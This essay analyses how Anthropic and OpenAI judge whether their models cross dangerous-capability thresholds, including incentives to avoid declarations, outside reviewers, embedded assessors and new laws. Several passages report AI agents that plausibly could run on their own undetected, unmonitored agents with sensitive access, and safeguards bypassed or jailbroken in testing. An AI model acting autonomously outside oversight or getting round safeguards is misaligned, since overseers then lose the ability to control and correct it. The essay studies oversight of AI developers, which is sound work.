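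Anthropic also began measuring the pace of progress directly. It combined hundreds of tests into one score, fitted one line to its earlier models' scores and another to its recent models' scores, and divided the second slope by the first. The threshold is roughly a doubling of the pace, and recent progress was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where Anthropic split the series. Few of the tests were hard enough for Mythos Preview, so saturation made this measurement less precise too.

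Anthropic argued that AI had not caused the faster progress. It interviewed the people behind the main advances, who said models had not helped them significantly. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least support in public, because the research details were sensitive. Anthropic also looked into several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major discovery and found them overstated.

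Anthropic's other argument was that its staff's productivity had not risen enough to double the pace of progress. Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but research also needs computing power for experiments. Anthropic calculated that doubling the pace would take a roughly 40-fold productivity gain. If progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, a fourfold gain makes progress only about 1.3 times as fast.

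Cotra estimates that a tenfold gain would be enough to double the pace of progress. If so, a fourfold gain speeds up progress about 1.5 times, well short of a doubling. But Anthropic's staff have also informally reported a 12-fold gain, which would speed up progress 1.6 times on Anthropic's assumption and 2.1 times on Cotra's. Whether a gain of that size doubles the pace therefore depends on an assumption that nobody has tested well.

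Anthropic concluded, "with less confidence than for any prior model", that Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold. Given what its staff reported, the conclusion was probably right. Still, Anthropic had handled doubt differently in 2025, when an open question about Opus 4 led it to apply stronger safeguards.

### From "not yet" to a crossing

In its June system card for a later model, Mythos 5, Anthropic described the model as "well below" its human engineers in AI research and improving at the expected rate. In September, it similarly judged Mythos 5.1 to be well below its researchers and engineers. These comparisons concern whether a model can replace people, but a model that falls short of every researcher could still double the pace of their work.

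The August Risk Report came between those two cards. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) notes that in the report Anthropic revealed a model more capable than Mythos 5. According to the investment site Webull, Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic added to its products. Anthropic became less confident that the threshold had not been crossed because its most concrete tests were saturating. It rated the risk "low", up from "very low" in February.

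Anthropic said publicly that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the version METR read was less definite. In that version, Anthropic's best estimate was just under 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording matched Anthropic's best estimate but left out the most important possibility, that the speed-up had already exceeded a factor of 2.

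METR then spent 11 weeks studying the pace of research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main result, that scores on Anthropic's combined index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. On a rough reading of that interval, there is about a 40 percent chance that the true figure is above 2.

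*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 when it included other developers' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. If AI caused 80 percent of a rise from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would account for a rise to about 1.7. Anthropic could reasonably argue from these figures that it was below the threshold, but could not claim to have ruled out a crossing.

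On 9 November, Anthropic released *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), two versions of one model with different safeguards. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the system card again found neither threshold crossed. He agreed with the finding on weapons but objected strongly to the one on automated research, citing METR's estimate.

Zinner reports that Anthropic decided in November, based on a forecast, that it had met the automated-research threshold after all. That decision apparently came after the system card, so the card's finding stood for three weeks at most. This shows that by November "not crossed" no longer meant that the model was safely below the threshold. The earlier findings may still have been right when they were made, since the models kept improving and a forecast can change.

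### Whether a model can help build a new weapon

Anthropic's judgements about novel weapons became less certain over the same months.

| Date and model | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| February, Claude Opus 4.6 | Not yet able to give the help in question; low risk, "with substantial uncertainty" |
| April, Mythos Preview | Not crossed, because of weak scientific reasoning and strategic judgement |
| June, Mythos 5 | Not crossed, but "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" |
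| September, Mythos 5.1 | Not crossed, held "with some uncertainty" |
| November, Mythos 5.2 | Not crossed |

In April, Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates to plan a biological catastrophe with Mythos Preview's help. Every plan had a critical flaw, although experts could consistently devise largely workable ones. The model did better on a narrower test of predicting how RNA sequences behave and designing better ones. Its average score on both tasks was in the top quarter when compared with 57 people from the leading edge of the field, but below the best person's. Only the planning trial still showed a clear gap between the model and the experts.

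The threshold's wording was a separate problem. In April it covered any model that could "significantly help" an expert-backed team make a weapon far worse than COVID-19. Anthropic acknowledged that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already did this by making people more productive. The company had meant something closer to constant access to a world-leading expert, and it judged Mythos Preview by that standard. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists the reworded threshold among the changes since February.

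Some such reading was necessary, because a good search engine might cross the threshold as literally written. But in June Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which is close to the wording it had set aside in April. An outsider could not tell from this how much more help the model would have had to give to cross the threshold.

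The November tests had the same gap. Teams worked on two scenarios, one on viruses that infect bacteria and one on rare-earth elements. Mowshowitz quotes the graders' estimate that reproducing the results without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days. The equivalent figure for Opus 5.5 was 8.4. Most participants said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. But no report had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still misjudged which ideas were new.

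These tests are not saturated, so the November finding on weapons was better supported than the one on automated research. But Mowshowitz asked what higher score would have crossed the threshold. Unless Anthropic sets that score before it tests a model, it can interpret any score below 10 as not yet crossing the threshold.

A mistake here would probably do less immediate harm than the uncertainty suggests, because Anthropic kept strong biological safeguards on the public versions of its models anyway. The finding would matter much more if someone stole the model or got around those safeguards.

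### A finding of "not enough evidence to classify"

When famine data are missing, the Famine Review Committee can classify a famine at a lower grade or make no finding. It made no finding for northern Gaza in May 2024 and again in August 2025, and it did not conclude either time that people there were safe. Anthropic's system cards use only two categories, "crossed" and "not crossed", and qualify the second with a statement about confidence.

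A third finding would require developers to say which of their evidence is still informative. For Mythos Preview in April, the assessment might have looked like this.

| Evidence | Could it show that the model was below the threshold? |
|---|---|
| AI research tasks | No, because they were saturated |
| Survey of 18 staff | Only weakly |
| Rate of progress | No, because the range of 1.86 to 4.3 included the threshold |
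| Interviews about what caused the faster progress | Yes, if the accounts were right, but the public could not check them |
| Daily use | Yes for replacing researchers, but much less so for doubling the pace |

On this evidence, Anthropic could have said that Mythos Preview probably could not replace its researchers, and graded that finding as reasonable. For the pace of progress, it could have written "not enough evidence to classify", given a rough probability that the threshold had been crossed, named the measurement that would settle the question, and set a date to reassess.

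The label would also need consequences. An unclassified area in a famine may get no extra help, and a developer that could avoid safeguards in the same way would have a reason to let its tests go out of date. The safer rule is to apply the threshold's safeguards until the developer has evidence that the model is below the threshold. Anthropic's planned measures for automated research are a small burden compared with halting development, so a 40 percent chance that the threshold has been crossed would easily justify them.

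Anthropic could object that its staff know a great deal about a model they use all day, and that reporting "unclassified" would ignore that knowledge. The IPC allows famine experts to use their judgement, but publishes a lower grade when they do. A developer could similarly report "not crossed, with reasonable evidence" if it had at least two independent kinds of evidence that could have shown a crossing, and outsiders had checked one of them.

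The evidence on whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace researchers would probably have met that standard by the time METR finished its review, because METR had run its own tests and the public had used the model for months. Mythos Preview could not have met the standard in the same way, because Anthropic never released it to the public.

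## Why a developer may delay or avoid a declaration

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's safety policy, wrote in February 2026 of "an enormous amount of pressure" inside the company to find that its models lacked dangerous capabilities. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to pause or slow its work if a model crossed either of two higher thresholds, one for helping state weapons programmes and one for dramatically speeding up AI research. Karnofsky thought such a pause or slowdown could badly damage Anthropic and bring the public little benefit, because competitors would keep going.

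The required safeguards were also out of reach. People generally understood the policy to require protection against state-backed hackers, and Karnofsky saw no way to provide that within two years except by halting development, perhaps for much longer. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that a model would cross one of the thresholds within those two years. The ASL-3 safeguards of 2025, by contrast, had been hard to build but achievable, and Anthropic applied them to Claude Opus 4 without proof that the model needed them.

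Karnofsky did not think that Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls. His account of the pressure is believable because it reflects badly on his employer, although it also supported a change he had sought for a year. His view that no call was unreasonable is less reassuring, because pressure has most effect on close calls, where either answer is reasonable. If ten such calls were each equally likely to go either way, all ten would favour the company by chance only about once in a thousand times, yet someone who examined them one by one would find nothing wrong.

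### The decision from the developer's side

Declaring a crossing is worthwhile when the probability that it has happened is above F / (F + L), where F is everyone's total loss from a false alarm and L is everyone's total loss from a missed crossing. With F = 1 and L = 9, the minimum probability is 10 percent. A developer bears nearly all the loss from its own false alarm, through delays and lost sales, but most of the harm from a missed crossing falls on other people. If the developer bears all of F and only one of the nine units of L, its own minimum is 1 / (1 + 1), or 50 percent. Between 10 and 50 percent, a declaration would benefit the public but leave the developer worse off.

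Sometimes declaring a crossing is against a developer's interest, however probable the crossing is. Suppose the required safeguards impose a loss of c on the developer whether or not the model has crossed the threshold, and prevent a loss of h if it has. The developer is then better off declaring only when p, the probability of a crossing, is above c / h. In the 50 percent case, c is 1 and h is 2. If the safeguards include a long pause that raises c to 3, a developer that is certain of a crossing loses 3 by declaring it and 2 by staying silent, so better tests would not change its choice.

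| What a finding requires | Cost to the developer | Its bar for declaring |
|---|---|---|
| A long pause | 3 | Never worth declaring |
| Weeks of delay | 1 | 50% |
| Extra monitoring and a public report | 0.2 | 10% |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why it helps to reduce what a declaration costs the developer. At a cost of 0.2, the developer's bar for declaring falls to the public's. Raising h would also lower the bar, for instance by making developers pay for the harm their models do. A company whose staff care about strangers already has a higher h than its finances alone would imply.

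### Avoiding a declaration without lying

A developer that would rather not declare a crossing can test late, test weakly, demand proof, narrow the definition or drop the threshold. None of these requires a false statement. Anthropic's record contains something resembling each of them, partly because Anthropic publishes so much about its own decisions.

In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished its latest round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, saying that the shorter one had favoured frequent tests over thorough ones. The delay was trivial, and Anthropic now reports its findings with each major release. Models that stay inside the company are harder to track. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model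 poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research. Because the 30 days begin only with that determination, delaying it would also delay the analysis. In the case of Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a crossing the day after it reached that conclusion.

Anthropic also admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic ways to draw out a model's ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. A similar doubt arose over Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. The *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that people had two to three hours for a task on RNA sequences, while the model had a text allowance worth about $50. The reviewers estimated that the people had two to ten times the model's resources, but still agreed the model had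 probably not crossed the threshold for new weapons. Nobody has shown that weak testing changed any of these findings.

The demand for proof is easier to establish, because it is in the policy's text. A model now meets the automated-research threshold only if Anthropic determines that it does, although a forecast can be enough for that determination. Under the old rule, which required safeguards if Anthropic could not rule out a crossing, a 40 percent chance that a model had crossed the threshold would have been enough to require them. Under the current rule, Anthropic can report that the same model has not crossed it.

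### How Anthropic has changed its thresholds

Anthropic has revised its thresholds six times since it published its first policy in September 2023.

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Turned a threshold for AI that can copy itself and survive on its own into a "checkpoint" that prompts more tests; added one for AI research | The ability, at the level first described, did not call for ASL-3 safeguards |
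| March 2025 | Split the research threshold into entry-level work and dramatic acceleration; added one for helping state weapons programmes | To clarify which abilities need more than ASL-3 |
| February 2026 | Dropped the entry-level research threshold and nuclear and radiological weapons; added sabotage by AI | Thresholds had proved ambiguous, and one company could not meet the highest requirements alone |
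| April 2026 | Specified that AI must double the pace of progress, not researchers' productivity | Readers had found the wording unclear |
| May 2026 | Required AI to replace scarce specialists before it counts as crossing the threshold for new weapons | To match the danger more closely |
| July 2026 | Excluded cases where AI only makes up for a slowdown in progress | Such a trend might continue without speeding up |

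Anthropic gave its February reasons for the rewrite as a whole. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund found no stated reason for removing nuclear and radiological weapons.

The entry-level threshold covered a model that could fully automate the work of a junior remote researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and took more subjective judgement than the company liked. Anthropic removed the threshold two weeks later. If a model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explained how the company had reduced those risks.

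The dates alone are weak evidence that Anthropic removed a test to avoid failing it. Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite since February 2025, before Opus 4.6 existed. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it also promised to write a report on sabotage risks for every clearly more capable model, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. It published the Opus 4.6 report on 10 February, so it was already doing much of the work that a crossing would have required.

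A better criticism, which does not depend on motive, is that the case against automatic pauses does not explain why Anthropic dropped this threshold. Karnofsky's argument about pressure concerned thresholds that would have forced a pause. The dropped threshold mainly required a document, so a developer had little reason to avoid finding that it had been crossed. In its current policy, Anthropic concedes that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with lighter duties, may be sensible. As of July 2026, it had not added any.

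The May revision changed what counts as help with a new weapon. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* describes the old threshold as focused on helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The new one requires a model to stand in for a world-leading specialist through the whole process from design to use. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model that made an expert team twice as fast without replacing anyone could have crossed the old threshold and would not cross the new one.

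This revision took effect two days before Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 4.8. The timing is weak evidence of motive, because Anthropic published at least seven system cards or Risk Reports between February and November 2026, and almost any revision would have come shortly before one of them. Anthropic had also acknowledged in April that the old wording was too broad. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts the replacement of experts as a reasonable main scenario but worries that Anthropic will now consider only that scenario.

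Suppose discoveries are getting harder, so that progress would have slowed to half its normal pace without AI, and AI tools double it. The observed pace is then normal, so under the July revision Anthropic would not count a crossing, even though half of its progress depends on AI. This choice is defensible because Anthropic meant the threshold to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. But a company could become heavily dependent on AI researchers without crossing the threshold for automated research.

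Anthropic has changed its safeguard requirements as well as its thresholds. In May 2025, the month it released Opus 4 under ASL-3, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders. It argued that the few employees who might be able to steal a model did not significantly affect the risk.

An honest company that learns as it goes would probably revise its thresholds when models get close to them, because vague wording starts to matter then, but a company looking for excuses would do the same. Mowshowitz expects any leading developer to modify a threshold, or find a way round it, if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He accepts that developers must sometimes loosen their rules, but thinks they should need much stronger reasons when a decision is pending. That seems right, because by then the developer knows which wording would suit it.

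### Whether weaker consequences make findings more honest

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. The policy always had an exception, which at first applied only in an extreme emergency. From 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

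Karnofsky argued that staff could write more honest Risk Reports once Anthropic had dropped the implied promise to pause, because an unwelcome conclusion would not bring excessive penalties. Anthropic had considered keeping the old structure and defining the higher safeguards so loosely that it could easily comply, but decided this would defeat the purpose.

Declaring a crossing still has some consequences. If Anthropic finds that a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and heavily redacts its Risk Report, an outside party must review the report. Anthropic also promises to delay development if it has such a model, clearly leads its competitors and cannot make a strong argument that the risk is contained. A company in that position would therefore have a reason not to declare a crossing, or to doubt that it was in the lead.

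Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to support it on balance. They think Anthropic had three choices. It could keep its pledge to pause, follow through, and fall behind. It could keep the pledge but use the exception, which would give it an incentive to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the pledge and explain why. They preferred the third choice, having already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

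They also thought that losing the pause meant losing a credible warning. A Risk Report that found the danger unacceptable but still defended a release would not get the same reaction. Other companies might copy the weaker promises without copying the reports. A company that blames competition for its weaker promises, they argued, should press harder for regulation.

Anthropic (2026) proposed such regulation in June. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A developer could not avoid coverage by running weak tests, though Anthropic acknowledged that a threshold based on capability might make sense later.

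In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz agreed in April that admitting the change was better than quietly breaking the promise later. But he argued that people had relied on the promise, and that their anger at a breach was supposed to enforce it. He expected that Anthropic would invest too little in precautions if it no longer faced the prospect of having to stop. He cites Chris Painter of METR, who feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm.

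Several people at Anthropic answered the critics. Drake Thomas said that precise thresholds set years ahead had distorted incentives and priorities, but admitted that the company's early statements had made its commitments sound much firmer than they proved to be. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, said that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training models while competitors were "blazing ahead". Karnofsky expected public embarrassment and poor performance reviews to keep staff working on safety goals, and doubted that the old policy had ever made them set all other work aside.

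Much of this dispute depends on how often Anthropic would have kept its old promise. Suppose a crossing would cause nine units of harm, and that a pause would prevent all nine while milder measures would prevent three. If Anthropic declares 80 percent of crossings when the consequences are mild, it prevents an average of 2.4 units per crossing. A policy that requires a pause does better only if Anthropic would declare the crossing and carry out the pause more than about 27 percent of the time. Karnofsky does not believe any leading developer would pause for long because of a voluntary policy. If he is right, the pledge was probably not worth the pressure it created. But Mowshowitz's objection also matters here, because a candid finding prevents no harm if no measures follow.

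The evidence since February slightly favours Anthropic's argument. In August, Mowshowitz wrote that he had been wrong to doubt the Risk Reports. Anthropic had voluntarily disclosed alarming things, including a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources, and had raised its rating of February's risk from "very low" to "low". In November, Anthropic decided that it had met the automated-research threshold, which might have forced a pause under the old policy. But its models had improved a great deal by then, so it might have reached the same conclusion even if the policy had not changed.

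Mowshowitz still wanted firm promises. Anthropic wrote in the August report that it would invest in a safeguard against hidden flaws in its code if this became necessary. He asked the company to say when that would be and what it would then do.

### Resistance to findings that bind nobody

Governments in Sudan and Ethiopia resisted famine findings even though the findings would not have obliged them to do anything. No IPC rule could have forced Sudan to open its border crossing, but its leaders expected a declaration to bring pressure.

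AI developers would face similar pressure even if a declaration had no formal consequences. A company that announces that its model has crossed a threshold may have to answer worried customers, regulators and its own staff, and critics may demand a pause it never promised. Six months after dropping its commitment to pause, Anthropic still sounded more confident in its public August report that it was below the automated-research threshold than it did in the version METR read.

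The comparison with famine is limited because a dangerous capability can also be a technical achievement, which gives developers a reason to declare it. Sudan's government had no such reason, since a famine usually shames a government.

### Reasons to overstate a capability

A developer that announces its model is too dangerous for ordinary release also tells investors and customers that the model is powerful. If the publicity is worth more to the developer than the safeguards cost, F becomes negative, because even a false alarm leaves the developer better off. It would then gain by declaring a crossing however weak the evidence. The Houthis had a similar reason to exaggerate hunger in Yemen, because a worse classification could bring more aid.

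A developer's desire for influence can also affect its decision. Anthropic originally hoped that crossing a threshold would help it persuade other companies and governments to act, so a company that wants regulation may be glad to find that it has crossed one. Karnofsky doubted that Anthropic would gain influence if it paused alone, and thought its rivals would probably find it easier to raise money and recruit.

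Neither incentive alone easily explains OpenAI's treatment of Astra. A company determined to avoid declarations would not have announced its doubts in August or given the model its highest rating in September. The break-in at Hugging Face had probably raised h by then, because another incident would have done much more damage to a company that had ignored a warning.

Publicity doesn't explain everything OpenAI did. The company held back training runs and delayed parts of the release. Its new safeguards could interrupt even work unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI also began reporting two previously unknown browser flaws to the software's maintainers. They can check that the flaws are real, whereas an exaggerated claim about biological weapons would be much harder to expose.

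Still, the "Critical" rating made good advertising. OpenAI briefed reporters on it on 1 September and released Astra two days later, with a safety overview that called it "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed". OpenAI had been strengthening its safeguards for weeks, and when it announced the rating, it also said they were good enough for release. By then the rating no longer threatened the product, so OpenAI's decision to announce it does not show what the company would have done if the safeguards had needed another year.

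## Who checks an AI developer's finding

A developer's incentives would matter less if someone else could examine its evidence and publish a different finding. The Famine Review Committee does this for famine. The government under review can't choose the committee's members or stop it from publishing, and other organisations can bring it cases. AI has no equivalent, but companies and governments have set up several partial versions. How independent each one is depends on who starts a review, who picks the reviewers, what they see, whether they can publish a disagreement, and what happens if they do.

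### Anthropic's outside reviewers

Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report if it concludes that a model crosses the automated-research threshold and heavily redacts the public version. The board, the chief executive, the officer in charge of the policy and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that the redactions are heavy enough to meet the second condition. But only the company can conclude that a model has crossed the threshold, so a finding of "not crossed" never triggers a compulsory review, even though a second opinion matters most for that finding.

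The Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can close this gap. According to Anthropic's log of policy changes, an April 2026 revision let the Trust request a review of any Risk Report and approve the reviewers. FEWS NET similarly could take Zamzam to the famine committee without the Sudanese government's agreement. But FEWS NET had its own analysts, while the Trust relies on the company's briefings and reports.

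The rules for reviewers are strong. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff, and their income should not depend entirely on AI companies. They see the report with only legally required cuts and judge whether the cuts in the public version are reasonable. They can publish any disagreement, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct, if they leave out confidential details. METR had enough freedom to call the evidence in the February report inadequate. Anthropic gave METR a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions for that assessment.

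However, a review can come too late to affect a decision. The chief executive and the policy officer approve a Risk Report before it goes to the board and the Trust. Reviewers receive it up to a week later, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. The public could therefore learn of a disagreement more than five weeks after the company acted. A disagreement doesn't change the finding either, because the same two executives have the final say on whether the assessment is adequate. A report needs approval from the board and the Trust only if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that competitors already pose.

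The review requirement covers Risk Reports, which appear every three to six months, but not system cards, where Anthropic publishes its threshold findings for each new model.

### OpenAI's outside testers

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is internal, so outside scrutiny of its ratings comes mainly from testers the company invites. OpenAI describes their work as a supplement to its own evaluations under the Preparedness Framework. Outside teams tested GPT-5 for deception, laboratory planning and cyberattacks, among other things. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI wrote that it had given outside testers early versions of its o3 model and that it reports their findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant".

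OpenAI also reviews some testers' reports before they publish them. METR (2025) disclosed a change that OpenAI requested to METR's review of the safety tests for gpt-oss, a model with public weights. METR had recommended that OpenAI provide clear criteria for its Preparedness thresholds, and it compared OpenAI's published paper with an earlier draft to discuss how the company had responded. OpenAI considered the draft confidential, so METR removed the comparison. METR's conclusions stayed the same, but its readers lost some evidence about how OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold.

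*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix reported problems before publication. Such a delay makes sense for a new jailbreak, which attackers could use, but much less for a disagreement about whether a model has crossed a threshold.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. On 1 October, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), the newspaper linked the dismissals to an allegation that the researchers had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

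OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and denied firing them over safety concerns or for speaking out. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave no further details about the violations.

The researchers gave a more detailed account. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He wrote on X that OpenAI had told him it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that OpenAI was still developing its rules during the investigation and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood.

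The other two cases differ. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang, who had access to an executive's email for recruiting, accidentally opened a sensitive message and reported it within minutes.

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a confidentiality rule while honestly trying to help a reviewer, especially when the rule is new. Outsiders can't tell whether that happened here, because OpenAI has not said what information the researchers mishandled or which policies they broke.

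Whoever is right, the case exposes a weakness in reviewers' access, which depends on employees explaining internal evidence and pointing out what is missing. Staff who see a colleague lose a job after working with METR, without knowing what the colleague did wrong, will probably tell the next reviewer less. OpenAI has good reasons to keep some information secret, since details of a security flaw could help an attacker. The researchers asked the company for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and such rules would also help it protect secrets.

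Famine reviewers depend less on insiders than reviewers of an AI developer's finding do. In Zamzam, MSF measured children for malnutrition without relying on the health ministry's figures, but nobody can test an unreleased AI model unless its developer allows it.

### The embedded assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would place assessors inside the company, with access to some internal models and training processes. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that this access is narrower than Altman had promised. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so such an employee can't warn them privately within the rules.

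Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to OpenAI employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's pledge.

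METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a study described in its *Progress Report* (2026). METR concluded that AI agents working inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on their own, on a small scale, without anyone's knowledge. The study is the closest the AI industry has come to having an outside panel judge several developers by one standard, but each company could have refused to take part.

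### Government testers

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models and their safeguards, usually with the developer's cooperation. A June 2026 White House executive order set up a voluntary scheme for US developers to share models with the government up to 30 days before release, according to CyberScoop.

Government testers are more independent of a developer than reviewers it chooses, but a worrying result from them does not stop a release. Before Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 that month, UK AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test. Anthropic released the model anyway and disclosed the result in its launch announcement.

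| | Famine Review Committee | Anthropic's reviewers | OpenAI's embedded assessors | UK AISI and CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts a review | The IPC's central office, a partner organisation or a divided working group | Anthropic or its Trust | OpenAI, by agreement with the assessors | Usually the developer, by giving access |
| Who picks the reviewers | The IPC's central office | Anthropic, with the Trust's approval | OpenAI | The governments |
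| What they see | All the evidence collected | An almost complete Risk Report | Some internal models and processes, and approved staff | Models and safeguards, often before release |
| Can they publish a disagreement | Yes | Yes, without confidential details | Yes, after a disclosure period | Yes, but developers also report some of their results |
| What follows | A classification, with no duty to act | Nothing binding | Nothing binding | Nothing binding |

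### What four laws add

Only the European Union gives a public authority the power to test a model and act on the result. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, when the developer's documents are not enough or when it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model, including source code, and order the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. These powers took effect in August 2026.

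The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to use qualified independent evaluators unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or the signatory has searched and found nobody suitable. The developer chooses the evaluators and defines its own risk levels. But the European Commission doesn't have to accept the resulting assessment, so it can find a systemic risk even if the developer reports that its model is below every threshold.

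California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they assess thresholds and use third parties, but it doesn't require them to use third parties. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million if a developer breaks its own framework or misleads the public about catastrophic risk. A court could therefore find that a developer did either, but no state body can decide in the developer's place whether a threshold has been crossed.

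SB 53 also protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone in the company with the power to investigate. It does not list outside reviewers, so Korbak's conversations with METR would not have had this protection.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar rules on frameworks. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) notes that developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Faster reports help after an incident, but a model can cross a capability threshold without causing one. The Act also creates a state office to assess large developers, but the office cannot replace a developer's threshold finding with its own.

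Illinois's SB 315 goes further on outside checks. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. If auditors check only whether a developer followed its framework, they would approve a company that ran a saturated test because its framework required it. An annual audit would also usually arrive after the decision. OpenAI, for example, took only 25 days to go from its first doubts about Astra to its "Critical" finding.

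### The June directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government had already halted a release using export law, which requires no finding about a capability threshold. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, in June 2026. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 was for vetted security organisations and had fewer.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
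| 9 June | Anthropic releases both versions |
| 11 June | Amazon tells officials that its researchers have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars access by foreign nationals without a licence, and Anthropic suspends both versions for everyone |
| 26 June | The department lets a list of organisations use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The department withdraws the controls |

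Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that, according to an Anthropic source, officials gave the company 90 minutes on 12 June to take the models down. Anthropic cut off all its users because it couldn't immediately verify their nationality. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government several times before the release and that nobody had objected.

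Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote in the letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The letter contained no technical finding. Lutnick didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, News Times (2026) reports, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties. According to an essay for the Harvard Law Review, it was also unsettled whether an AI company "exports" anything when it answers a foreign user's prompt.

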